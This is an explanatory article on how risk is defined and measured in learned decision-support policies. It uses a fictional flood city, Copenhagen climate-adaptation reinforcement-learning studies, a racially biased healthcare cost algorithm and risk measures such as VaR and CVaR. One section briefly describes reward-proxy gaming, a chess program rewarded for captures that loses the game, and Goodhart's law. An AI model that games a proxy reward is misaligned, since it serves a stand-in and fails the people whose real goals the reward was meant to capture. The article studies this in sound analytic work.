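# Risk in learned decision-support policies: measuring harm to people as well as financial and operational loss

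## What a learned policy optimises, and what "risk" means in it

A learned decision-support policy is a rule that a computer fits to past records or to a simulation. It recommends an action based on a description of a situation. A city might use one to help decide which district to defend against flooding, a hospital to help choose between treatments, and a firm to help set its stock levels. The policy is called "decision support" because people receive its recommendation and make the final decision.

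A computer finds a learned policy by searching many candidate rules and keeping the one with the best score on a measure somebody chose beforehand. That measure usually covers money, delay or service failures, and it includes harm to people only if somebody adds it. What it means to say that a policy "reduces risk" therefore depends on what the measure includes.

### A flood, two districts and three plans

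The following small example, with fictional figures, is used throughout. A coastal city has two districts, Harbour and Hill, and a 10% chance of a severe storm each year. Plan A protects Hill, and plan B protects Harbour. Plan C adds insurance to plan A, so the city pays $6m every year, storm or not, and the insurer bears the storm losses. Besides money, the table counts person-days without essential services. One person-day means one person without water, power or medical care for one day.

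| Plan | Money lost, storm year | Money lost, other years | Harbour person-days, storm year | Hill person-days, storm year | Average money per year | Average person-days per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: protects Hill | $50m | 0 | 30,000 | 2,000 | $5m | 3,200 |
| B: protects Harbour | $70m | 0 | 5,000 | 8,000 | $7m | 1,300 |
| C: A plus insurance | $6m | $6m | 30,000 | 2,000 | $6m | 3,200 |

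The averages exclude construction costs and are the storm figures multiplied by 10%, except for the premium, which the city pays every year. Plan A is the cheapest on average. Plan C costs $1m a year more but protects the city's budget from a bad year. The people of Harbour fare the same under both plans. Plan B is the most expensive, but it cuts person-days without services by about 60%.

### How a computer learns a policy

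The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making sequences of decisions (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). At each step, the learner receives a description of the situation, called the state, which might include the condition of each sea wall and the money left in the budget. It selects an action, such as raising the Harbour wall, and the world moves to a new state. This transition is partly random, so the model gives a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. The learner also receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook that sets out this framework, also requires the state to contain everything about the past that affects the future.

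The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The return varies by chance from one run to the next, so the standard aim is to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the problem is stated in losses, the reward is the loss with a minus sign.

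The discount factor γ is partly a technical setting, since without it an endless sum of rewards may be infinite, but it is also a judgement about how much the future matters. At γ = 0.97 a year, a day without water thirty years from now counts for 40% of a day without water today. The same discount applies to dollars, because dollars and days are combined in one reward. Murphy reads γ as an assumption that the whole process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ. For the city, that would mean a 3% chance each year that it no longer has to deal with floods. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so no policy would recommend a wall whose benefits come later.

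Q-learning is one common way to find the policy. The computer keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if one takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each trial step, which yields a reward r and a new state s′, it moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards what the step revealed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. After many repetitions the policy is easy to state: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. Other methods adjust the policy directly in whatever direction raises the expected return, or first learn a model of the transitions and then plan inside it. Methods that learn by trial also need some variety in what they try, and a simple recipe is to take a random action some small share of the time. No city can flood Harbour now and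 then to see what happens, which is why learning for decisions like these relies on simulations or on records of past decisions.

The city's values can enter that update only through the reward r and γ. A person-day left out of r has no effect on Q, however good the data.

Sutton and Barto's recycling robot shows how one reward value can change which action is best. The robot earns +1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and it needs rescuing. Suppose that a search on a low battery collects two cans on average when it succeeds, and ends in a flat battery one time in ten. The expected reward for the next step is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. With a penalty of −30 it would be −1.2, and the robot would do better to recharge. The −3 is the severity of a rescue, measured in cans, and data on batteries could not have supplied it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* also warns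 about rewarding intermediate goals. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but lose the game. A quantity that stands in for the real aim, as captures do here, is called a proxy.

A model that only predicts differs from a policy. It could estimate next year's chance of a storm accurately and still be useless for choosing among A, B and C, because the chance is 10% under all three. Choosing requires an estimate of what follows from each action and a valuation of those results. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, also treats predictions, recommendations and decisions as separate kinds of output. In practice the distinction is less sharp. An office that evacuates a district whenever the forecast passes 30% has a policy, and that threshold reflects how it values lives against false alarms.

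Problems in which a decision does not affect later situations are called contextual bandits. Murphy gives the example of a clinical trial in which the state is the patient's features and the action is the treatment. The flood table is also a one-step problem, but real flood planning is not, because a wall built this year will still be there next year.

### What a single number commits its author to

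The standard aim rests on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) sets out the assumptions a designer accepts with this hypothesis. The usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current step, can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms.

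The completeness axiom requires that, for every pair of outcomes, either one is ranked above the other or the two are judged equally good. On average, plan B costs $2m a year more than plan A and saves 1,900 person-days. If a council member believes that the money and the person-days cannot be compared, then strictly speaking no reward function represents their preferences. The independence axiom requires, roughly, that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles does not reverse the preference between them. Abel and colleagues point out that this excludes risk-sensitive aims. A designer can still build in some caution by making the reward fall faster than losses grow, so that one loss of $50m counts for more than ten losses of $5m, but the policy still optimises an average.

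Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derived exact conditions for when a single standard reward can express a task, and found that it cannot express most tasks with several objectives or most risk-sensitive tasks. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines similar limits, including the case where the task is to maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of a second above zero. It also shows that at least one of the difficulties with risk disappears once the designer adds information to the state. For the city, that might be a running count of the days each district has already gone without water.

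### Five uses of the word "risk"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by Sven Ove Hansson, separates five technical uses of the word. The flood city has an instance of each:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not happen: a week without water in Harbour.
2. The cause of such an event: the storm, or the low sea wall.
3. The probability of the event: 10% a year for the storm.
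4. The expected severity, which is the probability times some measure of how bad the event would be: under plan A, $5m a year, or 3,200 person-days a year.
5. The position of someone who decides with known probabilities, in the phrase "decision under risk" as opposed to "decision under uncertainty".

"Risk" can refer to how likely an event is or how much damage it does, and the two are easy to confuse. An engineer who reports that a measure "halves the risk" could mean a higher wall that makes flooding half as likely, or an evacuation plan that halves the damage but leaves flooding just as likely.

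Expected severity is the sense of "risk" closest to what a learned policy optimises, because its negative is an expected reward. According to Hansson, it entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct meaning. He cautions that "[o]ther measures of severity give rise to other measures of risk." There is therefore no contradiction in plan B being riskier than plan A when severity is measured in dollars and less risky when it is measured in person-days.

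Investors have also often measured risk by the standard deviation, which is how widely results scatter around their average, since the work of Harry Markowitz and others in the 1950s. On that measure, the city's yearly losses carry a risk of $15m under plan A, $21m under plan B and zero under plan C. The treasurer who buys the insurance can truthfully report that the financial risk is gone, even though Harbour still faces 30,000 person-days without services.

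The fifth use of "risk" assumes known probabilities. Hansson argues that fully known probabilities hardly exist outside textbook dice and coins, and that treating a decision as one "under risk" is a deliberate simplification. A flood simulation, for example, needs a probability for the storm. If a programmer enters 10%, the computer will find the best policy for a city where 10% is right, and it will ignore any doubt about that figure unless someone builds it in separately.

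Hansson has a deeper objection to measuring risk by probability and severity. Throwing a brick at somebody from a high building differs morally from throwing it down without checking whether anyone is below, and that difference does not obviously reduce to a difference in probabilities. Probabilities also do not capture whether people took on a risk themselves, accepted it from others, or had it imposed on them. The table above would be the same if the residents of Hill had campaigned for plan A and nobody had asked the residents of Harbour.

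### Objectives or harm: ISO 31000 and the AI Act

ISO's guideline *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018) uses a different type of definition, in which risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and an effect is any deviation from the expected, welcome or not. It defines a consequence as an outcome "affecting objectives", so an event that affects none of an organisation's objectives has no consequences in the guideline's terms and creates no risk. If the flood office's only objective is to keep yearly losses within budget, Harbour's 30,000 person-days do not count as risk until they start to cost the office money.

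In fairness to ISO, nothing stops an organisation from adopting better objectives. The older vocabulary in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* even gives health and safety and environmental goals as examples next to financial ones, where the 2018 text mentions only "different aspects and categories". ISO also counts as a stakeholder anyone whom a decision affects, or who believes that it does. But the guideline is about risks that organisations face, and the organisation sets the objectives. A policy trained to reduce risk in the ISO sense inherits them, gaps included. (The guideline is advice, with no certificate attached, and ISO has a replacement at the committee-draft stage.)

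Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act instead defines risk as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. The wording closely follows product-safety law, such as the 2023 regulation quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*. It adds severity to the general notion that Ebers starts from in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the likelihood that a hazard turns into actual harm. Under the Act's definition, Harbour's person-days can count even if the flood office has no goal that mentions them.

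The definition in Article 3(2) cannot be computed as written, because it gives no unit for severity, no formula for the "combination" of probability and severity, and no method for adding up harms to different people. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* points out that probability and severity sound like quantities, yet the Act applies them to fundamental rights, which invite a qualitative judgement. The Act's separate provision for assessing impacts on those rights does not supply a formula either, so whoever trains the policy has to choose the unit, the formula and the method of adding up harms.

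### Four choices inside every risk objective

There are four gaps to fill, and one line of notation holds them all:

risk(a) = ρ [ W( L₁(a) − b₁, …, Lₙ(a) − bₙ ) ]

Here Lᵢ(a) is the loss to person or group i under action a, in some outcome measure, and it depends on chance. The baseline bᵢ is what that loss is compared with. W combines the results across people, and ρ turns the distribution of possible totals into one number. A team that minimises average dollar loss has made all four choices, even if it never discussed them: dollars for L, zero for b, a plain sum for W and the average for ρ. In the flood city, these choices lead to plan A.

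If the outcome measure changes from dollars to person-days and everything else stays the same, the selection changes to plan B. Using person-days is also a choice, because this measure treats 30,000 people without water for one day as equal to 1,000 people without it for 30 days.

If harm is again measured in dollars, but ρ, the summary of chance, counts only the worst 10% of years, as conditional value at risk can do, plan C is best, at $6m against $50m and $70m. The importance of this choice is easier to see when the harm is deaths. Hansson compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the second option is better on average. By that standard, someone who prefers the first option out of a special dread of disasters is making a mistake.

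Another of his cases concerns how to combine risks across people. The choice is between one person facing a 90% chance of death and a hundred people each facing a 1% chance. Expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0, so minimising the plain sum selects the first option, which concentrates the risk on one person. In the flood city, plan A again has the lower total if a person-day in Harbour counts for less than 0.24 of a person-day in Hill. Few councils would write such a weight into their objective, but measuring losses in dollars can introduce one, for instance where Hill's houses cost far more to repair. One can also choose the order of calculation, either adding up people's losses and then averaging over chance, or working out each person's prospects and then combining them.

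The baseline is the choice most easily overlooked, because it cancels out in the simplest objectives. Subtracting a fixed amount from everybody's losses doesn't change how plans rank by average total loss. The baseline does affect the ranking when the objective counts only people who end up worse off than their baseline, which is how many of us understand harm. If plan A is already in place and serves as the baseline, then under plan B Hill goes 6,000 more person-days without services in a storm, and Harbour goes 25,000 fewer. Plan B scores 6,000 because Harbour's gain isn't counted, while plan A scores zero. A policy that minimises harm in this sense recommends keeping plan A, even though the city as a whole then goes 19,000 more person-days without services in every storm than it would under plan B.

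## What is counted: money, proxies and well-being

A reward that counts both money and days without services needs a price for each person-day. In a storm year, plan B costs the flood city $20m more than plan A and prevents 19,000 person-days without services. The learned policy recommends plan B if the price is above about $1,050 per person-day and plan A if it is lower.

Governments have several standard ways to put a value on a day without water or medical care, and these give very different results.

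### Units for a lost day

Transport planners put a price on time by observing what people pay to save it, for example by taking a toll road instead of a slower free road beside it. They usually value an hour differently for business and private trips, but a twenty-minute delay on a private trip is given the same monetary value whether the person is going to a café or a dialysis appointment.

To put a money value on deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life. Suppose that workers accept an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of dying each year if the job pays $130 a year more. A group of 100,000 such workers would receive an extra $13m a year and have one more death on average, so economists put the value of a statistical life at $13m. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure close to this. It is a price for small risks spread over many people, and nobody would accept it in return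 for certain death. It also rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety, so agencies usually apply one average to everybody. Unlike the workers in the example, who accepted the risk for pay, the residents of Harbour receive no payment for the risk they bear.

Health services often count quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in worse health counts for less. Researchers estimate how much less by asking people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who considers ten years with a condition as good as seven healthy years gives that condition a weight of 0.7. Officials can use QALYs to compare a drug that prolongs life with one that relieves pain, but QALYs measure only health. Extending the life of someone with a permanent disability adds fewer QALYs than extending the life of someone without one by the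 same amount. That objection led the US Congress to bar Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage.

A WELLBY, short for well-being-adjusted life year, is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Grief, fear and loneliness can all lower a person's score, while a QALY captures little of them. However, people adapt. Residents used to floods may give the same 7 out of 10 as people who have never had one, and the flooding then counts as no loss. Surveys also leave out people who died in the flood, so deaths have to be counted separately.

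The table applies these units to the 19,000 person-days that plan B saves in a storm. The city and the assumptions about it are fictional.

| Unit | Assumption | Value of what plan B saves |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 hours lost per person-day, at $20 an hour | $3.0m |
| QALYs | Health weight 0.3 lower, at $100,000 per QALY | $1.6m |
| WELLBYs | Life satisfaction 2 points lower, at $17,000 per WELLBY | $1.8m |
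| Deaths | 2 deaths prevented, at $13m each | $26m |

Plan B is worth its extra $20m only if it prevents deaths. The first three rows add up to only $6.4m, even though that sum counts some of the same suffering twice. A council member who still thinks plan B is clearly right is probably considering something else, perhaps a duty to give every district a minimum of protection.

The economist Amartya Sen distrusted money and satisfaction as measures of how well people live. He proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but could have chosen to eat. In the ICECAP-A questionnaire, adults answer questions about stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, and researchers convert the answers into a score from 0 to 1. Someone still has to choose which capabilities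 to include and how much weight to give each. Capabilities are also hard to observe, because records show what people did and seldom what they could have done.

An access index is a rough proxy for well-being. It counts the places a person could reach within a given time, whether or not they go there. A computer can calculate it from a map, so it suits a simulation. It leaves out whether a clinic, for example, has an appointment available and whether the person can afford it.

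### Copenhagen: from rain to reward

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and the University of Galway have tried several of these measures on Copenhagen, where a cloudburst in 2011 caused an estimated DKK 6bn of damage. In their simulation, a computer learns where and when to invest in protection against future cloudbursts. The project's page, DTU's *MA’AT*, describes lost well-being partly in Sen's terms, as a gradual loss of the capabilities people need for a fulfilling life, but the rewards in the group's published studies have been narrower.

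In the first version, described in *Climate Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Costa, Petersen and colleagues, 2024), the computer's only option was to raise a zone's roads by a metre. The reward added up road damage, the value of delays to motor traffic and the cost of construction, each with a weight of 1. By 2035 the learned policy had flood losses of DKK 13.6m, against DKK 29.1m for random choices. The flood model did not include the city's drains.

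Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, then trained two policies in the same simulated city centre, one to limit economic losses and the other to protect quality of life. The simulation covers 29 zones from 2023 to 2100, and every simulated year goes through the same steps:

1. **Rainfall.** The model draws one rain event from probability distributions based on the Danish Meteorological Institute's climate atlas, under an intermediate warming scenario.
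2. **Flooding.** A terrain model lets the water run downhill and fill depressions, which gives a depth for each street, cycle lane and pavement.
3. **Transport.** Simulated travellers go by car, by bicycle or on foot along the quickest route. Water slows them down, and at a certain depth it blocks the way. The model also counts the shops, services and other amenities that people can reach from each cell of a hexagonal grid, within a 10-minute walk, a 15-minute cycle ride or a 30-minute drive.
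4. **Impacts.** The model converts water depth into repair costs, and delays into kroner at the official Danish value of time. It values a cancelled trip at 80% of the value of time. From the counts of reachable places it computes a quality-of-life index.
5. **Action and reward.** The policy chooses among eight measures for draining roads or storing water, and the computer works out the reward.

The reward is a weighted sum over the zones i:

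R = Σᵢ ( β_I Iᵢ + β_D Dᵢ + β_C Cᵢ + β_Q Qᵢ + β_A Aᵢ + β_M Mᵢ )

I is damage to infrastructure, D is delays, C is cancelled trips, Q is quality of life, A is the cost of new measures and M is maintenance. Losses and costs need a minus sign. The user sets each weight β, and a weight of zero removes that item from the objective.

To build the index, the researchers first scored each hexagon in each category of amenity. They counted the reachable places, added a reduced share of the neighbouring hexagons' counts, and divided by the hexagon's population. They then divided the result by the 75th percentile for that category and capped it at 1. The index is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights from a regression on European survey data that predicts people's satisfaction with life in their city from their satisfaction with its amenities. It runs from 0, where residents can reach nothing,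 to 1, where every category is at or above its 75th percentile.

The cap sensibly prevents a tenth restaurant from making up for a missing pharmacy when a hexagon already has its full score for restaurants. But a flood that halves the choice in a very well-served block may not lower the score either. A thinly populated zone may also count as much as a crowded one, because the index divides by population and the paper describes no step that multiplies by population again when combining hexagons into zones.

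Residents of European cities indirectly influence the categories through the survey. The survey can't show how they would weigh access to a pharmacy against the cost of keeping the road to it dry.

### A tenfold difference in spending

The economic policy had a weight of 1 on every money term and 0 on quality of life. It took 0.103 measures a year and spent DKK 2.1bn by 2100. The quality-of-life policy had a weight of 0.5 on quality of life, 1 on the costs of measures and maintenance, and 0 on damage, delays and cancelled trips. It took 0.559 measures a year and spent DKK 20bn, or about €2.7bn. It also used a wider range of measures and spread the money more evenly over the city centre. (The paper does not say whether the yearly rates are per zone or for the whole centre. Per zone seems likelier, since eight measures in 78 years could hardly cost DKK 2.1bn.)

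Costa and colleagues conclude that a city needs a different strategy if it plans for quality of life. The direction of the result is believable, because spending money to keep clinics within reach doesn't improve a policy's score if the objective leaves out that access. The size of the difference is much harder to interpret.

The researchers chose the weight of 0.5 themselves and left other values to future work. Quality of life is scored from 0 to 1 and the measures cost kroner, but the paper doesn't state how many kroner a point on the index is worth. The simulation must still contain such a price, which has the same role as the $1,050 per person-day in the flood city, where a small change in the price can reverse the recommendation. Part of the tenfold difference therefore comes from an exchange rate that nobody consulted the residents about. Surveys and structured choices between plans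 are two ways to ask people for such a weight.

The second policy counts quality of life but, unlike the first, ignores flood damage and delays completely, so the study doesn't show what a policy that counted all three would do. Nor does the paper report how much quality of life the extra DKK 18bn buys, which a council would want to know first.

A companion paper, *Incorporating Quality of Life in Climate Adaptation Planning via Reinforcement Learning* (Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues, 2025), suggests how strongly the weight can affect the result. It uses weights that put quality of life well ahead of cost. The learned policy beat all five alternatives, including building only after an intense storm and building every four years to match the election cycle, but it scored only slightly better than choosing measures at random. According to the paper, costs mattered so little under these weights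 that even haphazard building did well. It lists a test of different weights as future work.

The group's most detailed study leaves quality of life out of the reward. Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation*, simulated 84,000 trips, 78% of them on foot, under three climate scenarios. The policy minimises the sum of damage, delays, cancelled trips, construction and maintenance. Under the intermediate scenario it scored 22% better than taking no measures at all. Its costs to 2100 came to about DKK 10.8bn (the paper prints a total ten times as high, but its components add up to this figure):

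| Component | DKK bn |
|---|---|
| Travel delays | 6.01 |
| New measures | 2.32 |
| Cancelled trips | 1.61 |
| Infrastructure damage | 0.79 |
| Maintenance | 0.04 |

More than half of the total is lost time, valued at the official price per hour, so that price has more influence on the policy than the cost of repairing roads. Some inputs are rougher. The researchers found no published estimate of how water depth slows cyclists, so they drew their own curve between those for drivers and pedestrians. They also note that their price for a cancelled trip excludes the economic cost of the missed activity.

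In the 2026 study, spending on new measures rose from DKK 1.73bn in the mildest climate scenario to DKK 3.27bn in the most extreme, which is less than double. The choice of what to count affected spending far more in these simulations, with a tenfold difference. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different versions of the model and the quality-of-life weight was arbitrary.

Costa and colleagues say that adaptation should not focus solely on economic impacts, and they name well-being and equity as next steps. In April 2026, DTU still listed quality of life and well-being among the planned extensions of the 2026 framework.

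Vandervoort, Costa and colleagues also proposed optimising how people feel, in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Integrate Subjective Wellbeing into Climate Adaptation Decision Making* (2025), but had no results yet. One obstacle is the lack of data on how floods change people's well-being over time. Luo and Morrissey tried to fill that gap in *Assessing flood-related wellbeing from public discourse in Ireland* (2026), using public social media posts from 2012 to 2025. They used large language models to score the posts for distress, feeling less able to cope, and connection to other people and to institutions. A related paper, *A population-level assessment framework for flood-related wellbeing from public discourse in Ireland* (2026), scored 224,000 posts and found that floods affected both distress and daily functioning.

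An access index does not measure any of this, since someone who can reach every shop in the city may still lie awake whenever it rains. But the posts come only from people who write publicly about floods, and if a city rewarded its policy for calmer posts, a good publicity campaign could increase the reward.

### How a proxy parts from what it stands for

The publicity campaign is an example of Goodhart's law. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point, saying that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

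Some simple mathematics shows how this can happen even if nobody cheats. Let G be the real goal, such as residents' well-being, and let ξ be the error in the proxy M:

M = G + ξ

The computer looks for the plan with the highest M. A plan can score well because it does a lot of good, or because the proxy happens to overrate it, and the search cannot tell the two apart. Suppose that G and ξ vary independently around zero, both along a bell curve. Then the real value one should expect from a plan with score m is

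E[ G | M = m ] = m × var(G) / ( var(G) + var(ξ) )

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, a plan that scores 4 delivers 2 on average. Half of the apparent gain is error, but a higher score still indicates a better plan.

The situation is worse if the error ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve, because the highest scores then come mostly from those errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the proxy eventually stops improving the goal, and a strong form, in which it makes the goal worse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. When neither had a heavy tail, dependence between them did not change the nature of the effect. They also constructed an example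 with a heavy-tailed error in which over-optimisation of the proxy occurs.

Finding out which case applies to a flood policy would require measuring well-being under plans that no city has tried. The 2026 Copenhagen model allows about 4 × 10²⁰¹⁶ different plans, while the survey behind the quality-of-life index describes European cities as they are. A proxy may be accurate across all of those cities and still badly overrate a plan unlike any of them, such as one that keeps every shopping street dry but cuts off a nursing home.

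A proxy can also fail because the correlation was never causal. If neighbourhoods with many amenities also have richer residents, and richer people are more satisfied anyway, reopening a flooded road will raise satisfaction by less than the regression predicts. People may also change their behaviour once they know that a measure is used to make decisions, as when US transplant programmes choose treatments that raise a patient's priority on the waiting list.

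### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented failure of a deployed proxy comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals decide which patients should get extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

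At the hospital in the study, patients with a score in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, a doctor received their details and considered whether to enrol them. The algorithm was supposed to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input.

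The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. When they simulated an algorithm without this gap, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

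The algorithm forecast costs adequately, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on poor patients' difficulties in getting to care, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. Because the algorithm was trained to predict costs, it ranked patients who received less care as if they needed less.

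This problem differs from that of heavy tails because the error was already in the past data and affected one group. More data of the same kind would not have removed it. The industry judged such tools by testing them against future costs, which would not have revealed the error either.

Cost was a defensible choice for the manufacturer, because the programme existed partly to save money and insurers record costs accurately. Health has no single measure, and a count of diagnoses is also a proxy, because someone who never sees a doctor has no recorded diagnoses. The researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way to predict total costs, avoidable costs, or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three performed reasonably well, even on outcomes they were not trained to predict. Yet the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% with total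 costs to 26.7% with chronic conditions. A comparison based only on overall accuracy could have hidden this difference.

The study also tested whether doctors corrected the bias in the score. Among the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment at the same rates within each score band would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore undid only a small part of the bias, although they had more information than went into the score and made the final decision on most patients.

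New York regulators responded within days. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that the regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the product, to show there was no problem or stop using it. The company defended the algorithm. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a solution. GovTech quoted the researchers' finding that an algorithm based on more than future cost reduced the bias by 84% in one example.

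*The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on algorithms in public administration, still treats this as the standard real-world case. It stresses that the problem went largely unnoticed until outsiders audited the system, and it recommends a safety office that can block a release and does not report to the people improving the metric. Audits of this depth are rare because few outsiders have the necessary access. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions, the objective it was trained on and the patients' later health. If they had seen only the predictions and costs, the algorithm would have appeared to work as intended.

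### A child-welfare score that predicts the agency

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score in child welfare since 2016. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, the staff who take the call see a score from 1 to 20, computed from county records, and decide whether to investigate. At the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides it.

The model's "risk" score is the predicted chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The developers used removal because the county has no complete record of which children are hurt, since much abuse never comes to light. The original version also predicted whether someone would report the family again after staff had dismissed the first call. Both outcomes are adults' responses to a family, and both depend on who is watching it. A family that relies on public clinics and benefits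 leaves more traces in county records than one that pays for a private therapist.

The score carries some information about danger. When its developers compared it with hospital records, they found that children with high scores had more injuries. This is a better test than checking whether the model predicts removals, because the hospital's diagnosis doesn't depend on the county's decision. But the hospital records can't show how much of the score reflects danger and how much reflects the county's practices. If the county removed half as many children, a model trained on the new records would give lower risk scores, even if every home were as dangerous as before.

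## How a range of possible losses becomes one number

Even after a city chooses a unit, such as dollars or person-days, each plan has a range of possible losses. A computer can rank the plans only if each range is reduced to a single number. The formula that does this is called a risk measure, and it is the ρ in the general risk objective. In the flood city, the risk measure determines whether plan A or the insured plan C ranks higher.

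### From the average to the worst case

Let L be the loss in a year, which depends on chance. Plan A has the lower expected loss E[L], which is the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Under this measure, a certain loss of $5m and a one-in-ten chance of losing $50m are equally bad. The measure suits an insurer with thousands of contracts better than a town that one storm could bankrupt.

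The variance is the standard deviation squared:

Var(L) = E[ (L − E[L])² ]

Designers often minimise the average loss plus some multiple of the variance. This penalises unusually good years as well as bad ones, so it can favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two ways of controlling a robot under four equally likely disturbances. The first gives losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second gives 2, 2, 3 and 4. Adding the average and the variance gives the second the better score, 3.44 against 3.75, because its losses vary less. A flood policy with this objective could improve its score by cutting off some water supplies in calm years.

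Value at risk, or VaR, is the level that losses exceed with at most a stated probability α:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ α

At α = 10%, VaR is zero for plans A and B, because each has exactly a 10% chance of any loss, and $6m for plan C. At α = 9%, it is $50m, $70m and $6m, so a small change in α moves plan C from worst to best. VaR also does not depend on the size of the losses beyond it. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, the costs are 1, 2 and 3 in one case and 1, 1.99 and ten billion in the other, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. VaR at α = 30% is 2 in the first case and 1.99 in the second, so the second is ranked as less risky.

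A related rule from finance, "safety first", maximises the probability of staying above a required level. *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (Cerulli and Caracciolo, 2025) applies it to public policy. If outcomes follow a bell curve and the required level is zero, the rule selects the option with the highest ratio of average to standard deviation. In the paper's simulation, a treatment yields 75 on average with a standard deviation of 65, and no treatment yields 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The rule recommends no treatment, although average welfare is then 30 instead of 78. If the required level is 25 instead of zero, safety first recommends the treatment, which is then more likely to reach it. The paper also applies the ratio rule to EU subsidies for 9,336 Italian farms. The rule did better than the actual allocation but produced lower average welfare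 than a rule that ignored risk.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share α of cases. A convenient formula for it is

CVaR_α(L) = min over q of { q + E[ max(L − q, 0) ] / α }

One can think of q as money the city sets aside in reserve. The city also pays a penalty of 1/α times any loss above q, and CVaR is the lowest expected total cost it can achieve by choosing q. Plan C has the lowest CVaR over both the worst 10% of years and the worst 20%, half of which are calm years. Over the worst 20%, its CVaR is $6m, compared with $25m for plan A and $35m for plan B. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

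The entropic risk measure gives large losses extra weight through an exponential:

ERM_β(L) = (1/β) ln E[ exp(βL) ]

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, describe β as the setting that trades average performance against caution. Near zero, the measure is close to the average. With losses in millions of dollars, plan A scores $5.1m at β = 0.001 and $6.3m at β = 0.01, which is worse than plan C's $6m. β also depends on the unit, so a value chosen for dollars has no meaning for person-days. A relative of this measure, entropic value at risk or EVaR, goes back to a probability level α:

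EVaR_α(L) = min over β > 0 of (1/β) ln( E[ exp(βL) ] / α )

It is never lower than CVaR at the same level. For the worst 20% of years under plan A, it is about $43m, while CVaR is $25m.

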